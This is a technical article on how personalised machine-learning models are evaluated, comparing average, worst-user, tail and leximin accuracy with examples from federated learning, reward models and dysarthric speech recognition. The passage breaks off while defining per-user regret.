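# Worst-user accuracy and average accuracy as objectives for personalised models

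## How the accuracy of a personalised model is counted

A personalised model is a machine-learning system that can give different users different predictions for the same input. Phone keyboards, speech recognisers and chat assistants use such models because people differ in where they hit the keys, how they pronounce words and what they consider a good answer. Developers usually train these models to be accurate on average and compare methods by that average. Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, surveyed twelve methods for federated learning, in which users' devices train a model together without uploading their raw data. They found accuracy figures for individual users for only one of the twelve. Developers can also judge a model by its accuracy for the user for whom it is least accurate, and this can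 rank the same models in the opposite order from average accuracy.

### Three ways to personalise

The most direct way to personalise a model is to give each user a separate one. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) did this in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* for one German speaker with dysarthria, a loss of control over the speech muscles. They continued training all the parameters of Whisper, a general speech recogniser, on this speaker's recordings. Before this training, Whisper's word error rate on the speaker's read sentences was 128.4%. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and superfluous words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. It fell to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings, 10.7% with 22.5 hours, and 9.7% with all the recordings, nearly 100 hours.

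Another design uses fewer resources by keeping one shared model and adding a few parameters for each user. Google's keyboard Gboard scores a tap by its distance from the centre of each key, but the direction in which people miss the centres varies from user to user. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (Sivek and Riley, 2022) describes a correction in which each phone keeps the user's last 800 or so taps, divides the keyboard into seven blocks of neighbouring keys and learns one average offset per block. The offsets take fourteen numbers per user, and the language model stays the same for everyone. Typing speed rose by 0.2 to 0.6%, and part of that gain came from retuning a general setting.

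Speech engineers do something similar with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026) compares several kinds for a single patient. The usual argument for adapters, which *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) repeats, is that retraining a whole model on a few hours of speech overfits. But for the German speaker, the adapter made 15 to 39% more errors than full retraining on the same recordings, perhaps because the speech was too different from anything Whisper had learned.

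A single model can also serve all users without user-specific parameters by taking each user's history as part of its input. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model of this type. A reward model scores a language model's responses so that the preferred ones score higher, and developers use the scores to train or steer the language model. P-GenRM takes in some of the user's earlier choices between responses, writes a short description of what the user seems to value, turns that description into weighted scoring criteria and uses them to score new responses. *HUOZIIME* (2026) applies the same idea to typing, with a language model on the phone and a layered memory of the user's habits. The reward model in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, taking both a learned vector for the user and a sample of that user's history.

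### Per-user error and its summaries

For the purpose of counting errors, a user is a source of cases. A case is an input x with a correct output y, and user i's cases follow a distribution D_i, which covers both what the user tends to ask of the model and what the right answer is for that user. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2020), in *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, describe each device in the same way, as a probability distribution over data. The per-user error of a model f is then

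e_i = the probability that f(x, i) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from D_i

and per-user accuracy is a_i = 1 − e_i. With N users, there are three common ways to boil the N numbers down to one:

- average accuracy: (a_1 + … + a_N) / N
- worst-user accuracy: the smallest a_i
- tail accuracy: the mean of the lowest a_i, taken over a fixed share of users such as the bottom 10%.

Tail accuracy lies between the average and the minimum. It equals the average if the tail includes every user, and the minimum if it includes only the worst one. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for federations of twenty simulated users, where the bottom 20% is the four users with the lowest accuracy. Some papers report a percentile as worst-case accuracy. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025), for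 example, reports the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles. A percentile is the accuracy of the user at one rank, so unlike a tail mean, it doesn't reflect how far accuracy falls below that rank.

*Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) points to a known weakness of scoring each user on their own cases. If a user's data contain only one class, a model that always answers with that class gets a perfect score without having learned anything. The paper's remedy is to test the model on all users' data and penalise it for giving that answer where it is wrong. The perfect score still correctly measures how well the model serves this user today, but it becomes misleading once the user's data change.

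A bigger difference comes from whether the average gives equal weight to each example or to each user. Many evaluations weight examples equally, so user i's accuracy counts in proportion to their number of examples, n_i. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025), for instance, defines global accuracy as Σ n_i a_i / Σ n_i. Gboard's figures also cover all words typed, so people who type more have more weight. Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018), in *LEAF*, a set of test data for federated learning, asked researchers to state which weighting they use. The choice can matter because some users supply far more data than others. LEAF's 1.66 million Reddit users supply an average of 34 comments each, with a standard deviation of 63.

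Suppose ten people use a model. One supplies 9,100 examples and gets 95% accuracy; the other nine supply 100 examples each and get 60%. Accuracy per example is (9,100 × 0.95 + 900 × 0.60) / 10,000, or about 92%. Accuracy per user is (95 + 9 × 60) / 10, or 63.5%. The per-example figure exceeds the per-user figure by the covariance between users' example counts, n_i, and their accuracies, a_i, divided by the mean of n_i. The two figures agree when n_i and a_i are uncorrelated. In Zhang and colleagues' study, groups of similar users had between 18 and 930 examples, yet accuracy was 65.3% per example and 65.2% per group. Accuracy for individual groups still ranged from 58% to 75%, so agreement between the two averages is not evidence that everyone gets the same accuracy.

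From here on, "average accuracy" counts each user once, although the training objective often weights users in proportion to how much data they have. Laguel and colleagues and Dehghanpour and colleagues both describe standard training this way.

### Pairwise preferences and the level of chance

A speech recogniser has a right answer to aim at, namely the words the speaker said. A reward model has none, so developers show a user two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x and record which one the user prefers. To get from these choices to scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write it for an individual user h:

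P(h prefers y to y′) = σ(r_h(x, y) − r_h(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_h is the score that the model assigns on behalf of user h. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The losses are summed over all pairs from all users. Zhao and colleagues attribute the neglect of rare tastes to this sum, because common preferences contribute more terms to it, and more consistent ones.

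The accuracy of a reward model is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response the user chose. Random guessing would be right half the time for any user, so chance level is 50%. Accuracy for a user can fall below that when the model keeps applying the majority's taste to someone with the opposite taste, as happened to minority users in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

A reward model can beat 50% without any information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that such models reach 70 to 75% on its personal preference pairs, since most people's wishes overlap with general standards such as clear structure. A user at 70% may therefore be getting nothing from personalisation. Accuracy also has an upper limit if a user's choice is a random draw, as Barreto and colleagues assume. If someone would pick y over y′ only 80% of the time, no model can be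 right about that pair more than 80% of the time.

### What follows from an average

A reward model with 100 users might be 95% accurate for 90 of them and 45% accurate for the other 10, which is slightly worse than a coin flip. Its average accuracy is (90 × 95 + 10 × 45) / 100 = 90%, and its median accuracy is 95%. Worst-user accuracy is 45%. Tail accuracy is also 45% for the bottom 10% of users, but it is 70% for the bottom 20%, because the model is 95% accurate for half of that group.

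How bad can it get at a given average? Let e be the average error, and let s be the share of users whose error is t or more. Those users alone contribute at least s × t to the average, and nobody contributes less than zero, so s × t ≤ e. Hence

s ≤ e / t

By Markov's inequality, the share of users with an error rate of at least t is at most the average error rate divided by t. With an average accuracy of 90%, up to 20% of users can therefore have an error rate of 50%, which is chance when there are two possible answers. This limit is reached when 80% of users have no errors and the other 20% are at chance. An average accuracy of 99% still allows 2% of users to be at chance, which is 20,000 people in a service with a million users.

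The extreme case requires perfect accuracy for everyone else, which real models rarely achieve. If even the best-served users have an error of at least b, the same reasoning gives s ≤ (e − b) / (t − b). With e = 10%, b = 5% and t = 50%, at most 11% of users can be at chance, compared with 20% when b = 0.

Average accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a model serves its worst user. If the average error across N users is e, one user's error can be as high as N × e, so once N reaches 1/e the average puts no limit on that user's error. For example, with ten users and an average error of 10%, one user could get only wrong answers.

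If the average counts examples, users with error t or more supply at most a share e/t of the *examples*, but they can be a larger share of the users. Of the ten users above, the nine who are badly served supply only 9% of the data, so a per-example error of 8% is compatible with poor service for nine users in ten.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Divi and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical table of nine keyboard users. The shared model averages 76.8% accuracy and the best personalised method averages 79.3%, but switching to that method helps only two users, each by more than 20 points. The other seven lose between one and eight points each.

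### What users compete for

Whether raising one user's accuracy lowers another's depends on how much of the model they share. Suppose a single classifier has no information about who is asking, and two people want opposite answers to the same question. If the classifier gives the first person's answer with probability p, the first person's error is 1 − p and the second's is p, so the errors sum to 1 for every p. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's response fails 49% of users every time, and one that picks responses in proportion to their popularity fails everybody about half the time. If p is the probability of giving the majority's response, average accuracy is highest at p = 1, while the worst-off user does best at p = ½, where everyone's accuracy is at chance. Neither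 result is attractive, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can avoid the trade-off by giving each group the response it prefers.

In theory, average accuracy and worst-user accuracy do not conflict when each user has a fully separate model. User i's error then depends only on user i's model, so improving that model does not affect anyone else. Fitting each user as well as possible therefore maximises both measures. However, the resources needed to build the models are still limited.

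The first constraint on a personalised model is the amount of data available. Caldas and colleagues trained a purely local model for each celebrity in a collection of photographs, with about 21 pictures per person. These models reached 65.3% accuracy, while a single model shared by all the celebrities reached 89.5%. More data can fix this, but someone has to produce it. Huber and colleagues worked with a speaker who read aloud for 92 hours, with long breaks because recording took so much effort. Other people's data can replace some of the user's own if the people are similar enough. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that a recogniser trained first on other dysarthric speakers and then on the individual did at least as well as a purely personal one. Whoever pays for data collection therefore has to decide whose data to collect, and that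 decision favours some users over others even when each has a separate model.

Model capacity becomes scarce as soon as users share part of the model. Barreto and colleagues compute a user's reward as a weighted sum of d features, where all users share the features and only the d weights are personal. About 30 ranked pairs were enough to fit the weights for a new (simulated) user. But the features are learned from the people in the training data, and if they cannot express a new user's taste, the model cannot capture it however many pairs that user ranks. Raising d helps up to a point. In their simulations, greater diversity of taste hardly reduced accuracy once the model had 32 or more features. With far too many features, the system turns into a set of separate models with too little data for each.

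Personalised models also take engineering effort. Zhao and colleagues note that separate models multiply the storage, deployment work and computation required. Huber and colleagues leave open how to serve many speakers at the same time, and their model for one speaker runs on a server because a phone would be too slow. Even Gboard's personalisation, with just fourteen numbers per user, needed tuning by hand. Sivek and Riley chose a setting for each of a dozen combinations of language and region, using live trials in which every group typed at least 90 million words, more than a language with few typists can supply.

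## How a high average can hide users who are badly served

A model can average 90% accuracy while performing at chance for a fifth of its users, though many models with that average have no such users. When a model does serve some users badly, the cause can be the training loss, the supply of data, the parts of the model that users share, or the way developers choose between methods. These causes often act together but call for different remedies, and more data does not always help.

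### Common patterns dominate the pooled loss

Training normally minimises one loss over everybody's examples. Let a share s of the examples come from a minority group B and the rest from a majority group A, and let L_A(θ) and L_B(θ) be the groups' mean losses when the model has parameters θ. The pooled loss and its gradient are

L(θ) = (1 − s) L_A(θ) + s L_B(θ)

∇L(θ) = (1 − s) ∇L_A(θ) + s ∇L_B(θ)

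Each training step moves θ against this gradient. If B supplies 10% of the examples, A's gradient counts nine times as much as B's. This is harmless if both groups benefit from the same changes. If they need opposite changes, training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel, which is where B's gradient is nine times as large as A's. A further step in B's favour would help B a lot and hurt A a little, but the pooled loss would rise.

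Minimising average loss can leave a small group with a much higher loss than a large one, even in a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose a share s of the examples comes from group B and the rest from group A. Let the best value of θ be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let each group's loss per example be the squared distance from its best value. The average loss, (1 − s)θ² + s(1 − θ)², is lowest at θ = s, where A's loss is s² and B's is (1 − s)². For s = 0.1 these are 0.01 and 0.81, so B's loss per example is 81 times A's.

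Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) show in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that the most accurate classifier without information about the user gives each input its most common label in the pooled data, so it is wrong for users who need a different label. They also prove that using information about the user can lower the average error by at least γε/2. γ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely label and the second most likely, given the user's profile, and ε is the probability that two randomly drawn profiles call for different labels on the same input. If 10% of users always want the opposite label from the other 90%, then γ = 1 and ε = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 9 percentage points. The actual reduction is 10 points, and only the minority benefits from it.

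The same paper tests this on 59,235 sentences that 1,481 people had rated from very negative to very positive. A language model trained on the sentences alone predicted individual ratings with 49.1% accuracy. Training with a min-max objective, which minimises the largest loss of any group, gave the same accuracy because the model still could not tell the raters apart. Adding the rater's age, income, politics and nine other attributes raised accuracy to 90.5%. Twelve attributes may come close to identifying a single person, so a coarser profile would probably help less.

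Changing the weights can help when the groups do not contradict each other. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data unlike their training data, includes a task of detecting toxic comments. It divides the comments into sixteen overlapping groups, defined by whom a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% in the worst group. Toxic comments are a minority of the data. When the researchers sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. The experiment changed only the weighting, although its groups are of comments and not of users.

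### Atypical users supply few examples

Giving a group more weight in training cannot replace examples that nobody collected. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, almost all of it normal speech according to *DARS* (2026), which generates synthetic dysarthric speech to fill the gap. About 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria, so even a collection that matched the population would contain about one hour of dysarthric speech in every 590. Those hours would be spread across several disorders that distort speech in different ways.

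Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, audited eight commercial systems on 17 and 18 September 2025. They used 732 recordings, each at least three words long, from eight speakers with dysarthria, and did not adapt any system to a speaker. The word error rates were:

| Dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest of the eight systems | Highest of the eight systems |
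|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Such systems usually have error rates below 5% on typical speech. Error rates also vary widely within the severe group. Averaged over the eight systems, the rate was 49.3% for one speaker and 77.5% for another. These figures are rough, since the speakers did not all read the same texts and one supplied only 20 recordings.

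A developer who watches only the average would hardly notice any of this. If everyone with dysarthria had an error rate 50 points above everyone else's, the average over the whole population would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

The speakers' choice of words does not explain these errors. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) compares recordings of dysarthric speakers with synthetic speech containing the same words. A small version of Whisper got 90% of characters wrong on the recordings, 30% on the synthetic speech, and 36% when the synthetic voice imitated the speakers. The gap is large, though the test used only one small model and a hard set of recordings, and synthesis may remove other difficulties besides the dysarthria.

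A model works better for people when it is trained on data from others like them. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that an older speech recogniser fine-tuned on dysarthric speech did better than Whisper on severe cases but worse on mild ones.

### Shared components can suit other people better

Personalised models usually share some parts across users, and a part learned from other people may suit a user badly. Mazankiewicz, Böhm and Bergés (2020), in *Incremental Real-Time Personalization in Human Activity Recognition Using Domain Adaptive Batch Normalization*, studied models that recognise activities from a phone's motion sensor. These models rescale their internal signals using means and variances computed from the people in the training data. The researchers replaced these with running estimates from the new user's movements, which required no labels.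 Across 44 people, accuracy rose by a median of 4% and by up to 14% for some.

Dehghanpour and colleagues measured the harm directly. Their twenty simulated clients held photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, standard collections with 10 and 100 classes. Each client's model had an encoder, which turned an image into features, and a private head, which turned the features into a label. The researchers gave each client every other client's encoder in turn, without retraining, and kept the client's own head and test images. They did this in three settings with three random seeds, for a total of 3,420 swaps.

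When each client had only three of the ten classes, 15.6% of the swaps lowered the client's loss, compared with 71.1% when each client had thirty of the hundred classes. In the remaining setting, each client's images had one of four rotations. An encoder from a client with the same rotation raised accuracy by 0.83 points on average, while one from a client with a different rotation lowered it by 3.46.

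A swap is harsher than ordinary sharing, which averages many encoders. In a separate test with rotated images, Dehghanpour and colleagues replaced each client's latest encoder with the average across all clients. Mean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.3%, and worst-client accuracy from 69.9% to 72.1%. Averaging within groups of similar clients added another 0.7 points to the mean and 0.5 points for the worst client. Both kinds of sharing therefore raised even the worst client's accuracy, though by amounts within the variation between seeds.

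### Choosing a method by its mean score

Developers choosing among several methods can easily pick one that fails a few users, as the main experiment by Dehghanpour and colleagues shows. It compares ten methods in eleven settings, with three random seeds each. The clients differ in which classes they have, in how common each class is, or in how their images are rotated. Eight settings use one type of network and three use a smaller one. Within a setting and seed, all methods start from the same network and divide the data among clients in the same way. Each client's test images follow the class proportions of its training images. The figures below are percentages averaged over the eleven settings.

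| Method | What it adapts | Mean | Worst client | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg-SE (baseline) | private heads on one shared encoder | 83.35 | 76.95 | 78.95 |
| FedBABU | whole model, fine-tuned by each client at the end | 87.58 | 55.32 | 73.78 |
| FedALA | each client's mix of shared and local parameters | 84.19 | 77.68 | 79.75 |
| FedCE | mix of several cluster models | 85.03 | 78.73 | 80.69 |
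| FedSoft | mix of several cluster models | 84.15 | 76.52 | 79.31 |
| IFCA | one model per cluster | 83.64 | 71.25 | 77.58 |
| PACFL | one model per cluster | 84.35 | 75.38 | 79.39 |
| EMD-CFL | one model per cluster | 82.43 | 71.72 | 75.45 |
| PFedCS | heads, combined across similar clients | 87.86 | 81.69 | 84.20 |
| HDC-FL | encoders, mixed across similar clients | 88.08 | 82.05 | 84.44 |

FedBABU's mean accuracy is half a point below the best, but its worst client's accuracy is more than 21 points below that of the baseline's worst client. The paper calls the baseline non-personalised, although its clients keep private heads. The paper's text names two clustering methods, IFCA and EMD-CFL, as falling below the baseline on worst-client accuracy, but in its reported results FedBABU, PACFL and FedSoft do too, FedSoft by less than half a point. Of these five, only EMD-CFL also has a lower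 mean than the baseline, so comparing means would not have revealed the problem with the other four.

On CIFAR-100 with uneven class proportions, FedBABU had the highest mean accuracy of the ten methods, 82.2%, but its worst client had 34.1%. Its four worst clients averaged 68.9%, so the other three must have averaged about 80%, and the failure was in effect limited to one client in twenty. HDC-FL averaged 79.8% in the same setting, with 74.5% for its worst client. A likely cause of FedBABU's failure is its last step, in which each client retrains the whole model on its own data for five passes. FedBABU's worst-client accuracy also depends heavily on chance. Its standard deviation between seeds exceeded 20 points in three of the eleven settings.

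Averaging over settings also hides cases where a method does worse than the baseline. HDC-FL has the highest worst-client accuracy overall, though its lead over PFedCS is too small to matter. But when each client had two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, HDC-FL's worst client got 83.5% and the baseline's got 88.7%. The researchers developed HDC-FL and reimplemented all the competing methods.

Selecting by the mean is harmless when every candidate helps everyone. Divi and colleagues ran four personalised methods on ten simulated clients with three ways of dividing the data, and every client did better than with either the shared model or a purely local one. Among commercial speech recognisers, however, the best system depended on the severity of the speaker's dysarthria. GPT-4o made the fewest errors on mild dysarthria, while AssemblyAI made the fewest on severe dysarthria, with an error rate of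 51.8% against GPT-4o's 60.1%. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares eleven recognisers and finds that systems with similar error rates fail in different places. Some left out a large share of whispered words that others picked up. All eleven made certain errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, so choosing a different one would not have avoided them.

The choice of accuracy measure also matters when developers choose settings within a method, such as the learning rate. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that tuning separately for each measure was crucial on two other WILDS tasks.

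### Real users of keyboards and review sites

The experiments on photographs use invented clients. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) is an early study with real ones. It tested next-word prediction on a Google phone keyboard, starting from a shared model trained on data from 1.5 million devices. Each participating phone split its stored text by time, fine-tuned the model on the older 80%, tested the shared and fine-tuned versions on the newer 20%, and reported both accuracies. More than 300,000 phones sent reports.

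The best of nine combinations of learning rate and batch size raised average accuracy from 0.166 to 0.19, and 47% of users gained at least 0.02. The worst combination lowered the average by 0.019. With small batches and a high learning rate, many users ended up with a worse model than they started with. With larger batches, the lower learning rate gave a higher average gain than the higher rate (0.018 against 0.015), but only 29% of users gained at least 0.02, compared with 39% at the higher rate. The higher rate also produced more large losses.

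The largest gains from personalisation went to users for whom the shared model had been least accurate. To protect users whom personalisation makes worse off, Wang and colleagues proposed a gate on each phone that accepts the personalised model only if it meets a set condition, such as doing better than the shared model on held-out text. The gate takes little computation, but its decision depends largely on chance when a user has typed only a small amount of text.

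In federated learning, developers may never find out that a model is failing some clients. Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that the privacy rules that keep users' data and outputs on their devices also stop developers from seeing how accuracy differs between clients. They classify the failures but report no measurements. The keyboard study suggests that the problem is partly solvable, since the phones sent back accuracies without uploading any text.

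The Amazon reviews task in WILDS uses a low percentile as its official score. A model predicts a review's star rating, from one to five, from its text. Reviewers are ranked by the model's accuracy on their reviews, and the score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile. The training data contain 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data contain 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, an average of 75 each. On the benchmark's leaderboard, a model trained in the standard way has an average accuracy of 72.0% and a 10th-percentile accuracy of 54.2%. With 75 reviews per person, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%, so it explains only part of the gap.

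Years of work have barely raised that score. On an earlier version of the task, a training method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) only matched standard training at the 10th percentile. LISA, the best method on the leaderboard, reached 54.7% but lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added 3.46 million reviews without star ratings, but methods that used such unlabelled data had limited success across the benchmark.

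The best later result comes from Zhu and colleagues, who gave the model 20 other reviews by the same person alongside the one to be rated. Its accuracy was 73.4% on average and 56.4% at the 10th percentile. The same network without those reviews reached 72.2% and 55.1%, so the gain is small, and a gap of 17 points remains. One likely reason is that a person's writing only partly shows how generously they give stars.

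### Which users more data would help

Some users are badly served only because the model has too little of their data. More data helps them, especially at the start. In the keyboard study, gains grew with the amount of text on the phone and, at the lower learning rate, then levelled off. For the German speaker with dysarthria, the first 1.4 hours of recordings brought nearly all the improvement, and the next 98 hours or so took only six more points off the word error rate.

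Other users have a pattern that the model cannot express. Zhu and colleagues give a small example in which the input x is a single number. For group A, x lies between 0 and 2, and the answer is "yes" above 1. For group B, x lies between 4 and 6, and the answer is "yes" above 5. The groups never disagree, since no input occurs in both. But a model with one threshold can put it at 1 or at 5, not both. If A makes up 90% of the population, a threshold of 1 gives the highest average accuracy. The model then answers "yes" to everything from B and is right half the time, but its average accuracy is 95%.

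More data from B would not help as long as B remained the minority, because 1 is the best single threshold even with unlimited data. If B's examples outnumbered A's, the threshold would move to 5 and A would be at chance instead. Using a separate threshold for each group removes all errors. Reward models can fail people with minority tastes for the same reason, when the shared features leave out what those people care about.

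A larger model can also provide the missing flexibility if users agree on the right answer to each input. When Zhu and colleagues classified images in four artistic styles, giving the model the style as an input added 1.4 points for a small network and 0.2 for a large one from the same family. A larger model does not help when two users want different answers to the same input, because a model of any size then needs information about the user.

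The remaining users label inconsistently, which limits how accurate any model can be for them. More data helps the model learn a user's more frequent answer, but it cannot raise that limit. *WILDS* raises the possibility that noisy labels cause part of the gap between groups in its toxicity task, since annotators may disagree more about comments that mention certain groups.

In pooled data, a person who contradicts themselves looks the same as two people who disagree. The sentiment ratings looked very noisy, with raters disagreeing about 40% of the time, but most of the apparent noise became predictable once the model had the raters' profiles. A developer can tell inconsistency from disagreement by asking the same user the same question twice. If the answers match, the user is consistent, and the low accuracy comes from the data or the model. The developer can find out which by collecting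 more examples from that user. If accuracy stops rising while it is still low, the model needs to change.

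## What a guarantee for every user can mean

A model with good average accuracy can still serve some users badly, so developers have to decide what to guarantee each user. They could keep every user's error below a fixed limit, make the largest error as small as possible, or compare each user's error with what another model would achieve. The best model often depends on which guarantee they choose.

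### An example with three systems

Suppose a service has three types of user, and its developers have built three systems. Suppose also, for now, that users of the same type get the same error rate, so a guarantee for each type is also a guarantee for each user.

| | Share of users | Lowest reachable error | Generic model | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
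| Type B | 30% | 8% | 13% | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Type C | 10% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 32% | 35% |
| Average | | 8.4% | 13.9% | 10.5% | 14.9% | 12.5% |

The lowest reachable error for a type of user is the error of the best model the developers could build for that type alone. It is high for type C, perhaps because these users' choices are inconsistent. The generic model has no information about the user. System 1 has the lowest average error of the three, although it gets nearly half of type C's cases wrong.

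Several of the guarantees below have the same form. Each user i has a benchmark b_i, and the user's error may exceed it by at most ε:

e_i − b_i ≤ ε for every user i

*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) uses this form for learning from several sources of data, with a separate classifier for each source. The benchmark is one of three errors: a known target error, the lowest worst-case error that one classifier can achieve across all sources, or the lowest error achievable on the given source. The last is the most demanding because it is never higher than the other two. Since the training data are a random sample, the inequality need only hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

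### A fixed limit and the min-max objective

The simplest guarantee is a limit γ on each user's error, so that e_i ≤ γ for every user i. A limit of 35% rules out only system 1 and does not rank systems 2 and 3, which both meet it. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) choose the model with the lowest average error among all those that meet the limit. In the example, this is system 3, with an average error of 12.5% compared with 14.9% for system 2.

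A single error limit rarely suits every user. No model can meet a limit below 30% for type C. A limit of 35% would allow seven times the lowest reachable error for type A, giving type A almost no protection.

Diana and colleagues also allow randomised models, which can do better than any single system. Suppose the limit is 40%, and the service tosses a fair coin for each case to choose between systems 1 and 3. The three types then have errors of 7%, 11% and 40%, and the average is 11.5%, one percentage point lower than with system 3 alone. The service has to toss the coin again for each case, because if it kept the result of a single toss, type C's error would be either 35% or 45%.

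The min-max objective makes the limit as low as it can go:

minimise over models h: max_i e_i(h)

System 2 is best by this measure, with a largest error of 32%. Compared with system 3, it lowers the error for type C by three points but raises it by three points for the other 90% of users. A system with an error of 31.9% for all three types would be better by this measure, though it would serve types A and B far worse. Worst-case objectives count a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off as an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer, and Cousins (2023) identifies this as their distinctive feature in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*.

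Minimising the largest error does not require equal errors. Type C's error cannot go below 30%, so requiring equal errors would raise the errors of types A and B to at least 30% without helping type C, which is levelling down. Diana and colleagues point out that a min-max model is at least as good for every group as any model with equal errors. If every group has error g under the equal-error model, the largest error under the min-max model is at most g, so no group's error exceeds g.

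### Leximin and the problem of ties

The min-max objective depends only on the largest error. If the developers built a fourth system with errors of 31%, 31% and 32%, it would tie with system 2, whose errors are 12%, 15% and 32%. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each system's errors from largest to smallest and favouring the system with the smaller error at the first place where the lists differ. Here the lists first differ at the second-largest error, so system 2 ranks higher, with 15% against 31%.

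Ties of this kind are common in practice. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) examined a passage-ranking task from TREC 2021, part of a long-running series of search evaluations. A run is one system's output for all the test queries, and each query gets a score that is higher when relevant passages are near the top. When Diaz scored each run by its worst query, 83% of the runs tied. Most systems score zero on at least one query, either because different systems fail on different queries or because some queries are too hard for all of them. Personalised models would tie in the same way if a few users' test cases were too hard for any model, since every candidate would then have equally low worst-user accuracy.

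Under leximin, two runs tie only if their sorted lists of scores are identical. A zero is a complete failure, and if both runs have zeros, the one with fewer ranks higher. Diaz compared the resulting rankings with rankings by mean score on several datasets. Most runs moved little, but one fell from 6th place to 36th and another rose from 31st to 9th. Diaz recommends using leximin alongside the mean.

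Small estimation mistakes can greatly change the errors that groups receive under leximin, as *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows. Suppose there are three groups and two models. The first model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the second has errors of 50.2%, 0% and 50%. Leximin selects the first because its largest error is slightly lower. But suppose the developers overestimate the lowest possible largest error by a tenth of a percentage point and accept anything up to 50.1%. They can then mix the two models equally, which gives errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. The second group's error has halved, but the third group's has risen from 0% to 25%. Measured errors are never exact, so developers cannot rely on leximin in its exact form.

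Diana and colleagues define an approximate version of leximin that is stable under small errors. To make it practical to compute, they replace the limit on the k-th largest error with a limit on the summed errors of every set of k groups. All of these sums are within the limit exactly when the sum of the k largest errors is, so leximin becomes a series of limits on the average of the k largest errors, one for each k.

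### The average over a tail

A tail average is one minus the tail accuracy of the worst-served share θ of users. In finance it is known as conditional value at risk. Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data*, use it as a training objective and define it as

S_θ = (1/θ) ∫₀^θ Q_α dα

Q_α is the error that at most a share α of users exceed.

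The choice of θ can change which system is best. For θ = 10%, the tail contains only type C, and system 2 is best with 32%. For θ = 40%, the tail contains types B and C. System 1 has a tail average of (10 × 45 + 30 × 10) / 40 = 18.75%, system 2 has 19.25% and system 3 has 17.75%. System 2 has the lowest tail average for θ below 20%, system 3 for θ between 20% and 50%, and system 1 for θ above 50%. At exactly 20%, systems 2 and 3 tie at 23.5%, even though type C's error is three points higher with system 3. A tail average does not depend on how errors are spread within the tail, or on anything outside it.

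Pillutla and colleagues show that the same number comes from reweighting the users:

S_θ = max Σ π_i e_i, where the weights π_i are non-negative, add up to 1 and are each at most 1/(θn)

With n users, each normally has weight 1/n. For θ = 20%, an adversary trying to make the system look bad could multiply any user's weight by up to five. So if a new user's data look like a mixture of existing users' data, and no existing user's share exceeds 1/(θn), the new user's expected error is at most the tail average, S_θ. The bound does not cover users unlike anyone in the training data.

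Tail averages are one of several families of measures between the average and the worst case. Cousins also describes power means, (Σ w_i e_i^p)^(1/p), where w_i is user i's weight and e_i is that user's error. The power mean equals the average when p = 1 and approaches the largest error as p grows. With p = 2, the three systems score 15.7%, 16.0% and 14.6%, so system 3 does best. Unlike a tail average, a power mean with p > 1 depends on every user's error, but it gives large errors more weight.

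### A limit on each user's regret

Type C's errors are high in all three systems partly because type C is hard to predict. Regret removes that part by subtracting the lowest reachable error, which is written e_i* here:

regret of user i = e_i − e_i*

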